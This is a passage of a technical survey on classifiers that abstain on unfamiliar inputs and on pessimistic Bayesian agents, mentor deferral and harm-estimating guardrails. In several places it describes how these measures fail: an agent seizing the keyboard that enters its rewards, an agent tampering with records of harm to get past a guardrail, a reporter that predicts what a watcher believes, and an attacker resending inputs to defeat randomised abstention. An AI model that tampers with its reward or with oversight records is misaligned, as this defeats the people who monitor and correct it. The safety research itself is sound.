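An imaginary adversary sees the answer probabilities and then picks the cost function that makes this total as large as possible. The goal is to keep that worst case low, as in maximin, but the condition on the average limits which cost functions the adversary can pick.

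That condition works like a budget. An input that is rare in training uses up little of it, so the adversary can make it very costly. Spending the whole budget on one input $x$ gives it a cost of $1/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, and this adds $\pi(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$ to the system's expected cost. Splitting the budget can't do better than spending it all on the input where this quantity is highest. If the system wants to hold the adversary to a total of $d$, it therefore has to ensure, for every input, that

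$$\pi(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)} \le d$$

Abstaining costs something too, so the system should answer as often as this limit allows:

$$\pi(x) = \min\left(1,\; d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right)$$

It always answers inputs that are at most $d$ times as common in the forecast as in training. Beyond that point, the probability of answering falls as the ratio grows. Adding the cost of the abstentions gives the worst-case total:

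$$d + k\sum_x \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{test}}(x) - d\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\big)$$

It remains to choose the $d$ that minimizes this total. Raising $d$ slightly increases the adversary's gain by the same amount, but it also reduces the loss from abstentions. Per unit of $d$, that reduction is $k$ times the combined training share of the inputs that the system doesn't yet always answer. Raising $d$ therefore lowers the total as long as that share is above $1/k$.

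The table applies the rule to three kinds of input.

| Kind of input | Training share | Forecast share | Ratio | Chance of answering, $k=5$ | Chance of answering, $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.22 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

With $k = 5$, raising $d$ lowers the worst-case cost as long as the inputs that the system sometimes declines make up more than 20% of the training data. Once $d$ reaches 0.78, the system always answers common inputs. The other two kinds make up only 10%, so 0.78 is the best value of $d$. The worst-case cost is then $0.78 + 5 \times (0.13 + 0.092) = 1.89$. With $k = 20$, the cut-off is 5%, so raising $d$ lowers the worst-case cost until the system always answers uncommon inputs too. This happens at $d = 2.22$, where the worst-case cost is 3.78.

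| Policy | Worst-case cost, $k=5$ | Worst-case cost, $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 10 | 10 |
| Always abstain | 5 | 20 |
| Best policy without randomness | 2.28 | 4.22 |
| Conservative classifier | 1.89 | 3.78 |

If the loss from abstaining is below 1, the system never answers, because even familiar inputs might have a higher average loss. If it is above 100, the system always answers. Between these values, the system always abstains on an input that could not occur in training, such as the overturned trailer, because $p_{\text{train}}(x) = 0$. Distributionally robust training with reweighted data could not prepare a system for that input, but a system that can abstain doesn't need the right answer to it.

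### Where the conservative classifier can go wrong

A cautious system with $k = 5$ still answers 8% of the rare inputs because the rule judges the whole policy at once and the adversary has only one budget. If the adversary assigns rare inputs a loss of 100, all other inputs have zero loss. Someone who knew that a rare input had arrived, and assumed the worst about it, would always abstain. Similarly, an agent offered two bets on the same coin gains from evaluating them together.

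A developer who worries about disasters may reasonably reject this argument. The derivation adds up costs across inputs, which makes little sense if one bad answer could stop the system from answering again. Never answering the rare inputs would remove the gamble. When $k = 5$, this would raise the worst-case cost only from 1.89 to 1.93, which seems worth accepting, though at $k = 20$ the increase is larger, from 3.78 to 4.22.

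Evidence about particular kinds of input can also reduce the need for caution. Suppose a separate test shows that the classifier's average cost on rare inputs is at most 3. Abstaining on them costs 5, so the system should answer them all, which lowers its worst-case cost to about 1.70. If the forecast contains many inputs of a kind that the developers have hardly tested, they can ask people to label some in advance.

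The forecast is a more serious weakness. Suppose the three kinds make up 45%, 15% and 40% of the inputs instead of the forecast 70%, 20% and 10%. With the answer probabilities chosen for $k = 5$, the worst-case cost becomes 5.44, which is worse than always abstaining. With a correct forecast, it would have been 3.0. The system could consider several forecasts and choose the policy with the best worst case across them, but this protects it only if one of the forecasts is accurate. Novel inputs are hard to forecast accurately because the system has not seen inputs like them before.

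The result also depends on how the developers describe an input. If each input includes a timestamp, every new input has a later time than anything in the training data, so its training probability is zero and the system abstains on everything. Removing the timestamp solves that problem, but the system may then treat a question as familiar after its answer has changed, such as which club Lionel Messi plays for. The formula doesn't specify which differences matter, so the developers have to decide.

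Finally, the derivation assumes that the system's answers do not affect later inputs. Taylor and colleagues give the example of spammers, who change their messages in response to spam filters. Randomness makes this worse because an attacker can send the same input repeatedly. If the system answers each rare input with a probability of 8% and draws afresh each time, sending nine copies gives a better than even chance of at least one answer. A system that forecast the repeats would lower the probability to compensate. It could also draw once for each distinct input and reuse the result, but an attacker could then change each copy slightly.

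### Using unlabelled inputs instead of a forecast

A system that can process its inputs in a batch doesn't need a forecast. The algorithm in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) takes labelled training examples and the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. It considers every classifier in a chosen family that agrees with all the training labels, and abstains where doing so minimises the total penalty for errors and abstentions if the worst of those classifiers were the true one.

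For questions with yes-or-no answers, the algorithm can search for the worst classifier by training one. It gives the original examples a very high weight and adds the new inputs, each labeled with the opposite of its own prediction. If a classifier can learn many of these opposite labels without contradicting the training data, the training data did not determine those answers. Abstaining on every input whose answer is undetermined would be too cautious, because the algorithm could then abstain on everything, even when the new inputs come from the training distribution. As with the adversary's budget, the relevant quantity is the number of answers that a single true classifier could make wrong at once.

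The guarantee has nearly the same form as the conservative classifier's. In the notation used above, the expected cost is at most

$$\min_{d \ge 1}\Big[d\,\varepsilon + k\sum_x \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{test}}(x) - d\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the usual bound on the error when test inputs do come from the training distribution. At $d = 1$ the sum equals the total variation distance between the two distributions. In the three-kind example that distance is 0.20, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $k = 5$ the bound is 2.0, close to the 1.89 that the conservative classifier achieves with a perfect forecast. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm gets this guarantee without knowing either distribution.

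This extends 2020 work by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, who gave the first guarantees of this kind for arbitrary training and test distributions. The guarantee replaces the forecast with the assumption that the true classifier belongs to the chosen family and that the training labels contain no mistakes. Finding the best-fitting classifier exactly is also intractable for many simple families, so developers would have to use approximate training and lose the guarantee. Kalai and Kanade warn that a system may abstain more often for some groups of people than for others, and that being able to abstain does not excuse developers from collecting representative data.

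### Combining doubt and novelty in one rule

The conservative classifier has the opposite fault to Chow's rule. It ignores the model's confidence, so it treats a clear digit and a smudged one alike if they are equally common. Narasimhan and colleagues derived a rule that uses both the model's confidence and how common the input is. They assume that inputs come partly from the training distribution and partly from a distribution of novel inputs, $p_{\text{new}}$. The loss is $c_{\text{in}}$ for rejecting a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting a novel one, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ for misclassifying a familiar one.

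The optimal rule compares the two possible decisions for each input. Accepting $x$ risks an error if the input is familiar and incurs the novelty cost if it isn't. Rejecting $x$ wastes a good answer if the input is familiar. Dividing both sides by $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ shows that the system should reject $x$ when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\Big(1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

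If $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, this is Chow's rule. If $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, the rule ignores errors on familiar inputs and depends only on novelty. Between these cases, the system requires more confidence to answer when the input looks more novel. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.4$, it requires 80% confidence when the ratio $p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{train}}$ is zero and 90% when the ratio is 0.125. Above 0.25, it always abstains.

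The conservative classifier uses the ratio $p_{\text{test}}/p_{\text{train}}$ instead. If the test inputs are a mixture of familiar and novel ones, both ratios rank inputs in the same order of strangeness. But the combined rule gives every accepted novel input the same fixed penalty, so it is better suited to routine errors of known severity. The conservative classifier allows for a penalty that grows as the input becomes rarer in training, which makes it better suited to failures whose size nobody can predict.

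To apply the combined rule, developers must estimate both the confidence and the ratio. An earlier method, SIRC, multiplied a confidence score by a novelty score, whereas the optimal rule adds them. Narasimhan and colleagues tested their version on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, mixed with an equal number of novel images. They counted an accepted novel image as three times as bad as a misclassified familiar one and averaged the resulting risk over different abstention rates. When the novel images were house numbers, the average risk was 0.307 with confidence alone, 0.258 with the better version of SIRC and 0.205 with the better version of their rule.

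The results were less consistent on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. One version of the rule beat all the competing methods on five of eight sets of novel images but did worse than confidence alone on the other three. On ImageNet-O, for example, it scored 0.378 and confidence alone scored 0.325, where lower is better. Even an optimal rule for combining scores depends on their quality, and Narasimhan and colleagues attribute such failures to the novelty scores they used, which were poor at detecting those images.

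They also trained a version on unlabelled images that included novel ones. When those novel images came from the same source as the ones in the test, a collection of photographed places, this version scored 0.199, better than the 0.318 of the best version trained only on familiar images. The extra data can worsen the score when developers guess the source wrongly. A version trained with random photographs scored 0.289 on the house numbers, worse than the 0.205 without those photographs.

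A more recent method doesn't require guessing what novel inputs look like. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025), the classifier predicts a class, then measures the input's distance from the nearest training example of that class. It abstains if the distance is extreme for the class, using a cut-off based on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. The developer chooses how extreme the distance must be without considering costs. An ambiguous digit that lies close to training examples of both 1 and 7 would pass this test, so a system that uses it would still need something like Chow's rule for familiar but difficult inputs.

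### Predictions that become less certain away from the data

Developers can also try to correct the confidence itself instead of adding a second score. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) designed a classifier whose predictions become uncertain where training data is scarce relative to test data. They describe it as a game in which the classifier chooses label probabilities to minimise its logarithmic loss on the test distribution, and an adversary then chooses the true label probabilities to maximise that loss. Logarithmic loss penalises confident mistakes severely. The adversary's probabilities must match certain statistics of the training data, such as the average value of a feature among inputs with a given label.

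Where training data is plentiful, these statistics restrict the adversary. Where there is none, it can choose any labels without changing them, and the classifier's best response is to give every label the same probability. The solution is a softmax with an extra factor:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\,\theta \cdot f(x,y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\,\theta \cdot f(x,y')\right)}$$

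Here $f(x,y)$ lists the features whose statistics must match, and $\theta$ holds their learned weights. Suppose there are two labels, and one has a score $\theta \cdot f$ that is 4 higher than the other's. An ordinary softmax would give the leading label a probability of 98%. With the shares from the three-kind example, Liu and Ziebart's classifier would give it 99.4% on common inputs, 86% on uncommon ones and 60% on rare ones. With its 95% threshold, the bank would accept the classifier's answer on common inputs and send uncommon and rare ones to the clerk. Chow's rule works again because the confidence now depends on how novel the input is.

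The usual correction for covariate shift is to weight each training example by $p_{\text{test}}/p_{\text{train}}$, so that the training data resembles the test data. A few examples with large weights can then dominate the result, and the classifier may still extrapolate confidently into regions with almost no training data. Liu and Ziebart compared this method and ordinary logistic regression with their own classifier on four datasets, drawing 50 biased training samples from each. On all four, their classifier had a significantly lower loss than a baseline that gives both labels a probability of 50%. The other two methods had a significantly higher loss than this baseline on three of the datasets.

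On the fourth dataset, Nursery, the two ordinary methods predicted better than the robust one because their assumptions about unseen regions happened to be right. Caution makes predictions worse whenever a model would have extrapolated correctly. The robust classifier can also be needlessly uncertain about inputs that are well represented in training if it has only a few simple statistics to match. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017) notes that more certain predictions where the training and test distributions overlap may require a larger set of features.

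Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, let developers state which features they expect to carry over to the new distribution. A developer might assume, for instance, that a vehicle's shape means the same at night as by day but its brightness does not. The paper also extends the method to other losses, including the plain error rate, since many applications depend more on accuracy than on logarithmic loss. All these versions assume covariate shift and require the ratio of training to test probabilities, which Liu and Ziebart treated in 2014 as a separate estimation problem.

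## Making an agent pessimistic about how its world works

The abstention rules described so far assume that a system's answers do not affect its later inputs. This assumption fails for an agent, a system that acts repeatedly in an environment, because each action changes the situation it faces next. For example, a delivery robot that drives into a stairwell may be unable to act again.

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward over time, but it doesn't know how its environment will respond. It therefore considers many world-models, or hypotheses about the observations and rewards that follow its actions. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior weight for each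 world-model. After every step, it raises the weights of the models that predicted the result well and lowers the others. The updated weights are its posterior.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a Bayesian agent that acts as if the worst of its more plausible world-models were true. They wanted the agent to avoid new kinds of failure, including ones that its designers could not define. The design is an idealisation, and a computer could run it only with a very simple collection of world-models.

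### A worst case over plausible world-models

The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. These models form its ambiguity set, $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in a world-model $\nu$ is the expected reward from the current step $t$ onwards:

$$V_\nu^\pi = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k\Big]$$

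Rewards $r_k$ lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case value, the one that achieves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut across a newly laid floor or follow its usual route.

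| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of shortcut | Value of usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new floor is sound | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The new floor is slippery | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The new floor will collapse | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All reward is about to stop, whatever the robot does | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises expected value takes the shortcut, which is worth 0.73 on average, against 0.58 for the usual route. With $\beta = 0.8$, the set contains the first two models, and a pessimistic robot also takes the shortcut, because the shortcut's worst case is 0.7. With $\beta = 0.95$, the set also includes the model in which the floor collapses, so the pessimistic robot takes the usual route. With $\beta = 0.98$, the set contains all four models, and both routes have a worst case of zero.

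Unlike an agent that starts with every possible probability, this one can learn, because evidence can remove models from its set. As with any set-based rule, every model in the set counts equally, however plausible it is.

### When the agent asks its mentor

A pessimistic agent is reluctant to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action on its behalf. The agent also keeps a posterior over mentor-models, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their posterior weights. It then calculates $X$, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model, and compares it with $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It defers to the mentor if

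$$X > Y + Z$$

where $Z$ is a new random number above zero, for example one drawn evenly from the range 0 to 2. It also defers if $Y = 0$, meaning that every policy has a worst case of zero.

In the example with $\beta = 0.95$, $Y$ is 0.6. Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor would take the shortcut. It draws the sound-floor model 60% of the time. $X$ is then 0.9, and the robot defers if $Z$ is below the difference of 0.3, which has a 15% chance of happening. It draws the slippery-floor model 25% of the time, and then has a 5% chance of deferring. In the other two models, $X$ is below $Y$, so the robot doesn't defer. Overall, it defers about 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.98$, it always defers. If the mentor crosses the floor safely, the models that predicted trouble lose weight, and after enough crossings the robot will cross by itself.

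In an unfamiliar situation, this agent's plausible world-models make different predictions. This lowers its worst-case value and makes it more likely to ask for help, so it doesn't need a separate novelty detector.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the robot driving into a stairwell. With a probability of at least

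$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor chooses the action that first causes it, or it never happens. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event.

The proof uses a model, $\mu_E$, that is identical to the true model until $E$ happens, after which all reward stops forever. Before $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so observations leave the weight of $\mu_E$ at a fixed fraction, $c_E$, of the true model's weight.

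As long as the twin's weight exceeds $1-\beta$, the twin must be in the ambiguity set, because the models outside the set have a combined weight below $1-\beta$. Any policy that causes $E$ at the current step then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers a policy with a worst case above zero if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

The protection can therefore fail only if the twin's weight falls to $1-\beta$ or lower, which requires the true model's weight to fall to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or lower. An unlucky run of observations could cause this. But the inverse of the true model's weight never increases on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$. Setting $k = c_E\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$ gives the bound.

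Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even think of it beforehand, but the collection of world-models must contain the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory. A program must also be able to recognise $E$ within a similar limit.

The bound applies to the agent's whole lifetime, so the risk does not grow with the number of decisions. However, it applies to each event separately and protects only against the first occurrence. If the mentor once drives through a fire door, that rules out the twin in which doing so ends all reward, and the agent may do the same later. The bound also covers only events that occur at the moment of the action. Taking an action that will probably cause a collapse next year counts as such an event, but recognising such an action may take far more computation than recognising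 a collapse.

The agent also avoids harmless novelties. It could even treat its thousandth step as an unprecedented event, since some twin world stops all reward at that step. If that twin is in the set, every action has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent asks its mentor to act. When the reward continues, the agent discards the twin. A classifier that treated every new timestamp as unfamiliar would have no such way to correct itself.

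### How pessimistic the agent must be

Suppose the true world-model has a prior weight of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001. To keep the chance of failure at or below 1%, the designers need

$$1-\beta = 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.0000001$$

The agent must therefore consider world-models that cover 99.99999% of its belief. Even with $\beta = 0.99999$, the bound on the chance of failure is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

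Cohen and Hutter note that a period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can help, because it usually raises the weight of the true model. If that weight reaches 0.5, the designers can set $1-\beta$ to 0.000005. But experience does not change $c_E$ while $E$ has not happened, so even if the agent became almost certain of the true model, $1-\beta$ could be no larger than about 0.00001.

The size of $c_E$ depends on how hard the event is to describe. Suppose each extra bit in a world-model's description halves its prior weight. Then $c_E = 0.001$ leaves about ten bits for describing the event, little more than one letter of ordinary computer text takes. An event that takes 100 bits to describe would require $1-\beta$ to be around $10^{-34}$. The designers can't calculate the right setting, because they know neither the true world-model nor the event.

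A guarantee requires this much pessimism, but much less may be enough to prevent some failures. Cohen and Hutter give an informal example of an agent whose operators in Oxford type in its rewards. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and the hypothesis that it depends on the number entered at the keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its set expects little reward from seizing the keyboard, because doing so would not satisfy the operators. The hypothesis about operator satisfaction needs only enough weight to enter the set, which a moderate $\beta$ might allow. Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on this argument unless it is made more rigorous.

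### Matching the mentor and departing from it

Cohen and Hutter also proved that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. These results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy. They also assume that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent eventually stops facing situations in which every action seems worthless.

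The reason is that every world-model that keeps a positive weight must come to match the true world on what the agent actually experiences. The worst-case value of the agent's policy then approaches its true value. If a mentor-model and a world-model remained plausible and together implied a noticeably higher value, the agent would keep asking the mentor. It would then learn how well the mentor's policy works, and either adopt it or stop expecting more from it.

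Neither result gives a number of steps. Cohen and Hutter note that no guarantee can limit an agent's total loss in fully general environments, because some contain traps from which the agent cannot recover.

Cohen and Hutter give an example in which even an extremely pessimistic agent can be distinguished from its mentor. Suppose a mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however high $\beta$ is, so an observer will eventually become 99% certain that the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that certain.

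This exposes a gap in the safety guarantee. The observer's certainty is itself an event, and if it meets the theorem's conditions, an agent with $\beta$ close enough to 1 will probably not take the final step that causes it. Because the event is certain to happen, the mentor will probably take that step instead, after the agent's choices have made it possible. A mentor who would never cause a disaster in ordinary work might still cause one after the agent has brought the situation close to disaster.

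### Whether a safe agent would be useful

An agent pessimistic enough to be safe may defer all the time, leaving its mentor to do all the work. The proof that deferral eventually becomes rare does not rule this out, because reaching that point may take longer than anyone would run the agent.

A simple calculation shows roughly how many more demonstrations a more pessimistic agent needs. Suppose an agent initially considers two world-models equally likely. In one, an action is harmless, and in the other it causes trouble 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent rules out the second model after 293 trouble-free demonstrations. With $\beta = 0.9999999$, it needs 1,604.

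Cutting the share of belief that the agent may ignore by a factor of 500,000 takes relatively few extra demonstrations. But a rich collection of world-models contains such a rival for every kind of action, and the mentor would have to demonstrate each kind.

Cohen and Hutter still expect a moderately pessimistic agent to outperform people. They tentatively suggest that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. An agent with $\beta = 0.99$ could use those patterns. But at the level of pessimism in the worked bound, it could count on using a pattern only if it was 99.99999% sure the pattern was real, and there may be far fewer such patterns.

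Cohen's later essay *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes a more practical version, in which an adversary learns a world-model. The adversary makes the agent's rewards in this model as low as possible, but the model must still predict past observations and rewards almost as well as the best available one. The agent then trains inside the model. If lying always led to low reward in the training data, the adversary can choose a model that punishes every lie, including lies that no person would catch. Cohen argues that new actions are no longer out of distribution for the policy, since the agent can try them in the world-model first.

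This replaces a search over all world-models with ordinary training, but it loses the guarantee. The theorem requires the twin to be in the set, whereas a trained adversary might never find the model in which a particular new action ends badly.

The essay applies the same idea to getting an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose a system guards a diamond and a thief fools the camera. Two reporters trained on human labels could both fit the training data, one by describing the diamond's real state and the other by predicting what a person watching the video would think. An alarm that goes off when any plausible reporter indicates a theft will work as long as one of them describes the real state.

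Cohen also suggests making the agent pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as "Am I telling a lie right now?", and neutral about everything else. The agent could then ignore far-fetched dangers unrelated to those questions, which should make it far more useful. But the designers must name the dangers in advance, so this approach gives up protection against failures that nobody thought of. Another suggestion is to make bad models more complex, so that the agent needs less pessimism to include a good model among those it considers.

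Cohen argues that excessive pessimism would be a graceful failure rather than a catastrophe, but this depends on whether the agent's fallback is safe. An office robot can safely wait for instructions, but a car that stops on a motorway to ask for them could cause a crash.

*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) extended the theory to an agent that imitates a demonstrator. If an event is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts, the theory also puts an upper bound on its probability when the imitator acts. The pessimistic agent and the imitator both need good estimates of their own uncertainty, which take a lot of computation. Cohen therefore developed a faster form of Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Its computing time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, while the standard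 method's grows with the cube of that amount.

### A guardrail that estimates the risk of harm

Pessimism can also be built into a separate check on an agent's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm might be too high. They compare the guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. Averaging the members' estimates of harm could hide a minority's correct warning. Using the highest estimate is safe, but it gives an absurd theory the same influence as a well-supported one.

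Suppose three theories assess a proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% |
| B | 0.20 | 20% |
| C | 0.10 | 90% |

The weighted average is 13.7%. Bengio and colleagues' first rule picks the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, which is theory C, so the estimate is 90%. They proved that, with enough independent observations from a fixed distribution, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The result does not include how many observations are enough, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce independent observations.

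Their second rule drops the independence requirement. It goes through the theories from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and the theories above it. With $\alpha = 0.15$, it keeps A and B, and the highest estimate is 20%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it also keeps C, and the highest estimate is 90%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it keeps only A, whose estimate of 1% is far below the average. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest estimate never falls below the true risk.

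With a prior weight of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0001. This is a thousand times less demanding than the requirement on $1-\beta$ in the earlier calculation, because $c_E$ no longer appears. The theories already estimate the probability of harm, so the guardrail doesn't need a twin that penalizes an unnamed event. But it does need data about what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing that data to future work.

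An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. One theory might predict harm itself, and another only what the records will contain. Their predictions match until someone tampers with the records, so earlier data cannot be used to distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail will probably keep both theories. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once tampering succeeds, the false records are evidence for the second theory.

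Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a game with ten possible actions. Ten hidden yes-or-no settings determine the average reward of each action. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and the episode ends, which creates a conflict between reward and safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each version of the guardrail.

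With $\alpha$ close to 0, the second rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, though it sometimes had both more explosions and less reward than that guardrail. When an action's true risk was 50%, the rule usually underestimated it at large values of $\alpha$.

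The theory helps to explain this result. The game has 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at the start, so a 99% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00001. At that level, the guardrail must account for very unlikely settings. Even in this small game, where the computer could calculate every posterior exactly, designers had to choose between a strong guarantee and a useful agent. Risk also accumulates over steps. A guardrail with access to the true risks that allowed actions with a 10% risk could still let an agent face a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 steps.

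Later proposals keep the guardrail but apply it to more capable systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate whether another system's proposed action violates any plausible interpretation of a safety policy. It would also reject questions whose premises have near-zero probability, since estimates based on them are unreliable.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if giving it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% increases them by about 0.70, and raising it from one in a million to two in a million increases them by about 0.69. The rule therefore treats the two cases almost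 alike, although the first adds 10,000 times as much risk. The paper's theorems put an upper limit on the probability that training produces a predictor whose use with the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm too far.

### When the true world is not among the models

Cohen and Hutter's theorem and Bengio and colleagues' bounds assume that the prior gives the true world-model positive weight, and they guarantee nothing if it doesn't. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption harmless in theory by including every world-model that a computer program could represent, but no real agent can consider all of them.

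*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the problem with a sequence of coin flips. An agent assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and estimates the chance of heads as $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. In fact, the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After seven flips, the agent gives heads a probability of 67%, and the next eight flips are all tails. It then gives tails a probability of 65%, and the next 16 are all heads. Pessimism about the bias would not help much, because the range of plausible biases narrows as data accumulates, and none of them predicts the long runs.

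The essay argues that this problem is unavoidable. An agent's computer is part of the world, so a complete world-model would have to include the agent, and an agent cannot use a hypothesis more complex than itself. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, belief will still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can be close on average and still wrong about a rare disaster.

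*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa, sets out infra-Bayesianism, a framework that allows hypotheses to be incomplete. A hypothesis might specify that every other bit in a sequence is 0 and leave the remaining bits open. Mathematically, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent still learns which hypotheses fit its observations, and it assumes the worst only about what they leave open. It can therefore benefit from a regularity in the world without modeling everything else.

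The essay on Bayesianism gives an example with two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of either answer. A predictor, Omega, chooses one of the questions, and an agent can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent that sees no connection between Omega's choice and its own errors expects to gain 5 cents. But if the answers are independent, the agent has only a 25% chance of being right about both. By choosing a question the agent has wrong whenever there is one, Omega can make it lose 75% of the time, for an average loss of 47.5 cents. An infra-Bayesian agent that makes no assumption about how Omega chooses includes this possibility in its set and declines to bet.

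The framework also addresses a problem that arises when an agent is cautious over a set of environments. Judging decisions one at a time can undo a good plan. Diffractor and Vanessa describe a fair coin and two possible environments. In the first, an agent earns 1 for correctly naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The plan with the best worst case is to always say "tails", which earns at least 0.5 on average in either environment.

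Once the coin has landed heads, both answers have a worst case of 0, so a simple update makes the agent indifferent. An infra-Bayesian agent also remembers what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which contributes 0.5 to the average in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With those amounts included, saying "tails" has a worst case of 0.5 and saying "heads" 0.25, so the agent keeps to its plan.

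*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves limits on how much reward an agent loses while learning when its hypotheses are sets of this kind. An adversary may choose any distribution in the set at each step, based on what has happened so far. The limits improve on earlier ones in two special cases. The paper does not address how much computation the agent would need. Infra-Bayesianism by itself also does not prevent an agent from falling into a trap while it learns, and it is uncertain whether simple incomplete hypotheses would contain enough detail for an agent to act well in the real world.

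In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that reinforcement learning largely ignores Knightian uncertainty, or uncertainty about events that nobody can anticipate or assign a probability to. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the world stays as it was in training, and Bayesian methods require someone to define the possible hypotheses in advance. Optimising hard against the risks in a model can make an agent more fragile when something outside the model happens.

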